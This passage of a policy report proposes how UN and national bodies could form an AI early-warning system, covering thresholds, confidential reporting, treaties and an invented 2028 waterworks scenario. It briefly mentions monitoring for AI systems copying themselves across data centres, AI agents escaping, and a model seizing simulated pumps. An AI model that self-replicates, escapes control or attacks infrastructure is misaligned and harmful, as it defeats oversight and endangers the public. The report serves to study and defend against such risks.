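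Governments also learn from an experiment only if they can compare the results. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and New York's law gives them 72 hours. Over a few years, regulators could find out whether the shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or just hastier reports. That comparison requires both states to count the same things, and the participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues say that California and New York have coordinated their definitions for this reason. Other countries could also coordinate their definitions without agreeing on deadlines, penalties or their view of the US government.

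## How could the existing reviews become a working early-warning system?

The UN Panel, the Safety Report and the national testing institutes already perform many of the functions of an early-warning system. But none of them has to share its findings with the others, and no government has to respond to a warning. Connecting them means deciding who assesses a danger, what starts a review, who may see confidential evidence and what governments do after a warning.

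### Who should assess the danger?

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford University held a workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on that discussion and argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted. Including every country makes a body slow. Relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence, much of which companies hold. Covering AI's benefits as well as its risks attracts more governments but leaves less room for frontier AI.

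They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the most advanced systems. This second report would continue the Safety Report under a permanent host outside the UN.

Governments instead built a UN Panel that reports every year without needing their approval. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led UN report because it might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. Both concerns have some basis, since the Panel's first report is broad and no government has endorsed it. But a panel on the Carnegie model could hardly have assessed the Hugging Face breach within three months. The General Assembly probably made the better choice for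 early warning, provided that governments get involved later, when it is time to respond.

The Safety Report still has no permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts, including the International Science Council, a non-governmental umbrella group for scientific bodies.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
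| Network of national testing institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

These ratings date from 2024, and Pouget and colleagues called them initial indications. The OECD looks like the safest choice for a bulletin that has to appear on time, since it has long produced regular technical reports and already collects AI incidents and company reports. But China isn't a member, and a warning from a group of mostly rich countries may have little influence in Beijing.

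### What should start a review?

One review is already scheduled each year. In a negotiating paper of February 2025, the United Nations (2025) proposed assessments "at least once per year", which would have allowed more. The final resolution provides for only one, so anything faster has to be a thematic brief.

A capability threshold can trigger a review before anyone is hurt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A yellow line would be a good trigger for an international review because it leaves time to act. The EU's code of practice has developers estimate when they might build a model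 beyond their highest current risk tier, which could give authorities even earlier notice, before the model exists.

Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, eight hadn't done so. If thresholds are to trigger international reviews, the testing institutes should set them, and companies should not be able to change them.

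When a model crosses a threshold, the result should be an assessment rather than a shutdown. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that passes a test of dangerous ability isn't necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Righetti suggests first asking what result would persuade policymakers to act, then designing a test that could produce it.

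An incident is better evidence than a test, but it comes later, and no rule yet obliges the UN Panel to respond to one.

A request from governments would be new for the Panel. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation is a precedent. Governments supply its data, commission reports and review drafts, but don't approve the results. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, which changes much faster than radiation science and has far more money and power at stake. Governments could also use requests to harass a rival's companies. One safeguard would be to require each request to have the support of, say, ten governments from at least three regions, and to let the Panel refuse if it published its reasons within two weeks. The Panel could adopt such a rule itself, since the resolution lets it issue briefs "as it deems necessary". Forcing the Panel to accept requests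 would require a new decision by the Assembly.

### Who should see the confidential evidence?

Pouget and colleagues suggest *trusted intermediaries*, which would collect data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. Testing institutes could do this. A reporting law could encourage accurate reports, as could a "safe harbour" that shields companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose.

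Anonymised totals would work well in a quarterly bulletin, but they're of little use in an emergency, when a waterworks needs to know which model can attack it and which pumps are vulnerable. Urgent notices would therefore have to name the model and the vulnerable equipment, and go only to people who need those details.

Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers when testing for the most dangerous abilities. Researchers they cite expect that an institute may be able to do this only for models developed in its own country. Other countries would have to accept its results, even though the home government may want to protect a successful company. The World Internet Conference proposes starting with shared methods and joint tests, and exploring mutual recognition of results later. In the meantime, an institute abroad could repeat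 a less sensitive version of the test through ordinary access to the model, without seeing its weights.

Only a company's employees can reveal results that it never shows to an institute. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But a model can be dangerous without any breach of the Act, and neither law was written for reports to an international panel. Such a panel can keep an employee's name secret, but it can't stop the company from firing them. National laws would have to extend their protection to employees who report to an international contact point.

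Companies will object that an angry or mistaken employee could leak trade secrets and set off a false alarm. This risk is manageable if a tip only starts a confidential check and a public warning requires evidence from someone else.

### What should governments do with a warning?

The World Internet Conference's proposals on incidents are the most modest and probably the easiest to adopt. They include specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating a case, deadlines for a response and a common set of facts to include in every report. Governments would also hold rehearsals modelled on Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had several countries practise their response to a major outbreak. The proposals don't specify the deadlines or who would pay.

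Rehearsal matters because many governments could receive a warning but be unable to act on it. Of the 24 countries in the conference's survey, about two-thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery.

China has gone further than most in describing AI as an emergency to plan for. In April 2025 President Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The national emergency plan released that February had already listed AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues fit possible measures to the four phases of China's emergency system:

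| Phase | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Agree on capability thresholds and the safeguards due at each; set up channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious queries and for AI systems copying themselves across data centres |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model, inside the company as well as outside; notify authorities |
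| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; update safeguards; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a policy of this kind, but a survey they cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. The measures are also domestic, though the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference in July 2026 called for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", so China may be open to linking its system with others.

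Scholefield and colleagues propose a much stronger response, a *conditional AI safety treaty*. Testing institutes would set a threshold of computing power and audit any model above it at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to ensure the developer paused. Customs records, energy use and inspections would help other countries check that development had paused.

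Of these proposals, only this one ties a finding to a compulsory halt, but it is also the hardest to achieve because it needs both the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues accept that it may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk, and some of the researchers they review think treaties are out of reach for now. In the meantime, governments could each publish what they would do at a given level of danger. These promises wouldn't be binding, but others could see which governments had kept them.

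### A worked timetable

The timetable below is an illustration. No body has adopted it, and the deadlines are only suggestions.

| Layer | Who does it | Output and deadline | What governments owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Testing institutes and a shared contact point | Confidential notice to every country within 72 hours of a credible signal | Acknowledgement within two days |
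| Quarterly bulletin | Safety Report team | Short public list of what has changed, in mid-January, April, July and October | Nothing |
| Event-triggered brief | UN Panel | Public assessment, with a probability, within 30 days of a confirmed notice | Written reply within 30 days |
| Annual synthesis | UN Panel | Full report eight weeks before the Global Dialogue | Public answer to each main finding at the Dialogue |

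Thirty days is tight but plausible, since the Panel published its brief on Hugging Face only 26 days after METR's investigation. A government could reply briefly that it accepts the finding and will act, rejects it for stated reasons, or lacks the staff to judge it.

Now suppose that the Assembly has renewed the Panel and the Dialogue, and that the following invented events take place in 2028.

| Date | Actor | Event |
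|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Developer | A new model takes over the pumps of a simulated waterworks in 3 of 20 attempts, which crosses an agreed threshold |
| 9 February | Developer and its home institute | The developer reports the result, and the institute passes it to the contact point |
| 11 February | Contact point | Every country receives a notice that puts the chance of the attack working on real pumps at 15% |
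| 25 February | Institute in a second country | A repeat of the test on real pump controllers is complete |

The notice of 11 February gives governments two options. Any waterworks can check its logs and list its internet-connected pumps at very little cost. Disconnecting them costs more, but forty cities decide that a 15% risk justifies it.

In the first ending, the model succeeds on the real controllers in 9 of 20 attempts. The contact point confirms the notice that day and raises the probability to 90%. The developer postpones the release and restricts the model's use inside the company, while the manufacturer repairs the controllers. On 8 March the UN Panel publishes its brief, which covers the likelihood, the possible damage and the precautions, but not the method of attack. Governments have until 7 April to reply. The April bulletin lists the governments that replied, and the Dialogue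 takes up the unanswered cases in the summer.

In the second ending, all 20 attempts fail. This alone is inconclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight. But the second institute also finds that the attempts failed because the real controllers reject a factory password that the simulator accepted. The contact point withdraws the notice the same day and explains why, the Panel publishes no brief, and the April bulletin records a false alarm.

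If disconnecting cost each of the forty cities €1 million, they spent €40 million on a danger that didn't exist. A 15% chance of €20 million in damage to each city still justified the precaution, but some cities will be slower to disconnect next time. Publishing every notice's probability and outcome once a year would let the cities check whether 15% warnings come true about 15% of the time. That would take many notices, so the contact point would have to earn trust for several years without much of a record.

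Both endings depend on the developer reporting its result. If it doesn't, and an employee contacts the institute on 1 March, the notice goes out about three weeks later than it should have. If nobody reports the result, nobody in the system learns of the danger until the company publishes its safety report or the pumps stop.

### Where the timetable could fail

A developer could influence the process at the start, because its own testers decide how hard to look for a dangerous ability. A powerful government could then delay a notice about one of its companies. Repeating the test abroad guards against a false result only if the result leaves the country. Random inspections of test records by the home institute would help limit the developer's influence, but there is no technical solution to a government's delay.

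The Panel's independence is in question too. Ahmed reported in September that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN General Assembly wants voluntary contributions made public but doesn't ask for members' declarations of interest to be published. The Panel could publish both and keep members from working on briefs about companies in which they have an interest.

The reform proposals also warrant some caution. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led that report, co-wrote the Carnegie paper and chairs the EU's scientific panel. None of this shows bias, but agreement among these works is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

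Duplication is easier to deal with, because the timetable gives each body a different job and they can share incoming signals without having to agree on conclusions. Pouget and colleagues suggest a memorandum of understanding, shared advisers and joint events, but warn against making one report wait for another. The quarterly bulletin should therefore come out on schedule even if the UN Panel is still arguing over a brief. A single new organisation would be tidier, but governments would have to start negotiating again, and it took what The Global Observatory calls an "arduous process", led by Costa Rica and Spain, to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue alone.

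The staff cost looks modest. The system might receive 200 signals a year and spend two working days on each, repeat 20 tests at 20 days each, and produce five briefs at 100 days each and four bulletins at 60. That would take 1,540 working days, or about seven full-time people. These figures are guesses, and they leave out computing power, secure offices and the annual report. Even several times this cost would be small for governments as a group. The source of the money is a harder problem than the amount. A steady contribution from many governments would be safer than large gifts from a few donors. Hiring may also be difficult, because people who can judge frontier models could earn far more at the companies they would be judging.

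Countries without technical staff would get little from a notice that only an expert could understand, so each notice should list in plain language what to check, what to switch off and whom to call. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional testing institutes for countries that can't support their own, and the World Internet Conference recommends low-cost public tools, materials in local languages and long-term regional training. Only three of the 24 countries in its survey were in the lower-middle or low-income groups, and countries were selected partly by how much public information existed, so preparedness in the rest of the world is probably worse than the survey suggests. Some countries may need money for an emergency team before they need faster warnings.

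The most serious threat is that a leading AI state refuses to take part. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). If either stayed out, the system could not monitor many of the most important models before their release. It could still learn a good deal afterwards, because institutes elsewhere can test any model that people can download, and the EU can demand information about models on its market.

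Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for pressuring a state that refuses. An international organisation would certify countries that meet common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This might work against a small country, but restricting trade with the United States would cut most governments off from many of the best models, and they have just gone 18 days without two of them.

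Asking very little of the two leading powers, the United States and China, would be more realistic. The United States has agreed to an incident channel with China, so it may also accept a contact point that makes no rules. The notices should go to both governments whether or not they join, because an AI agent that escapes in one country can do damage in another. In return, each government would need to provide a phone number that someone answers at any hour.
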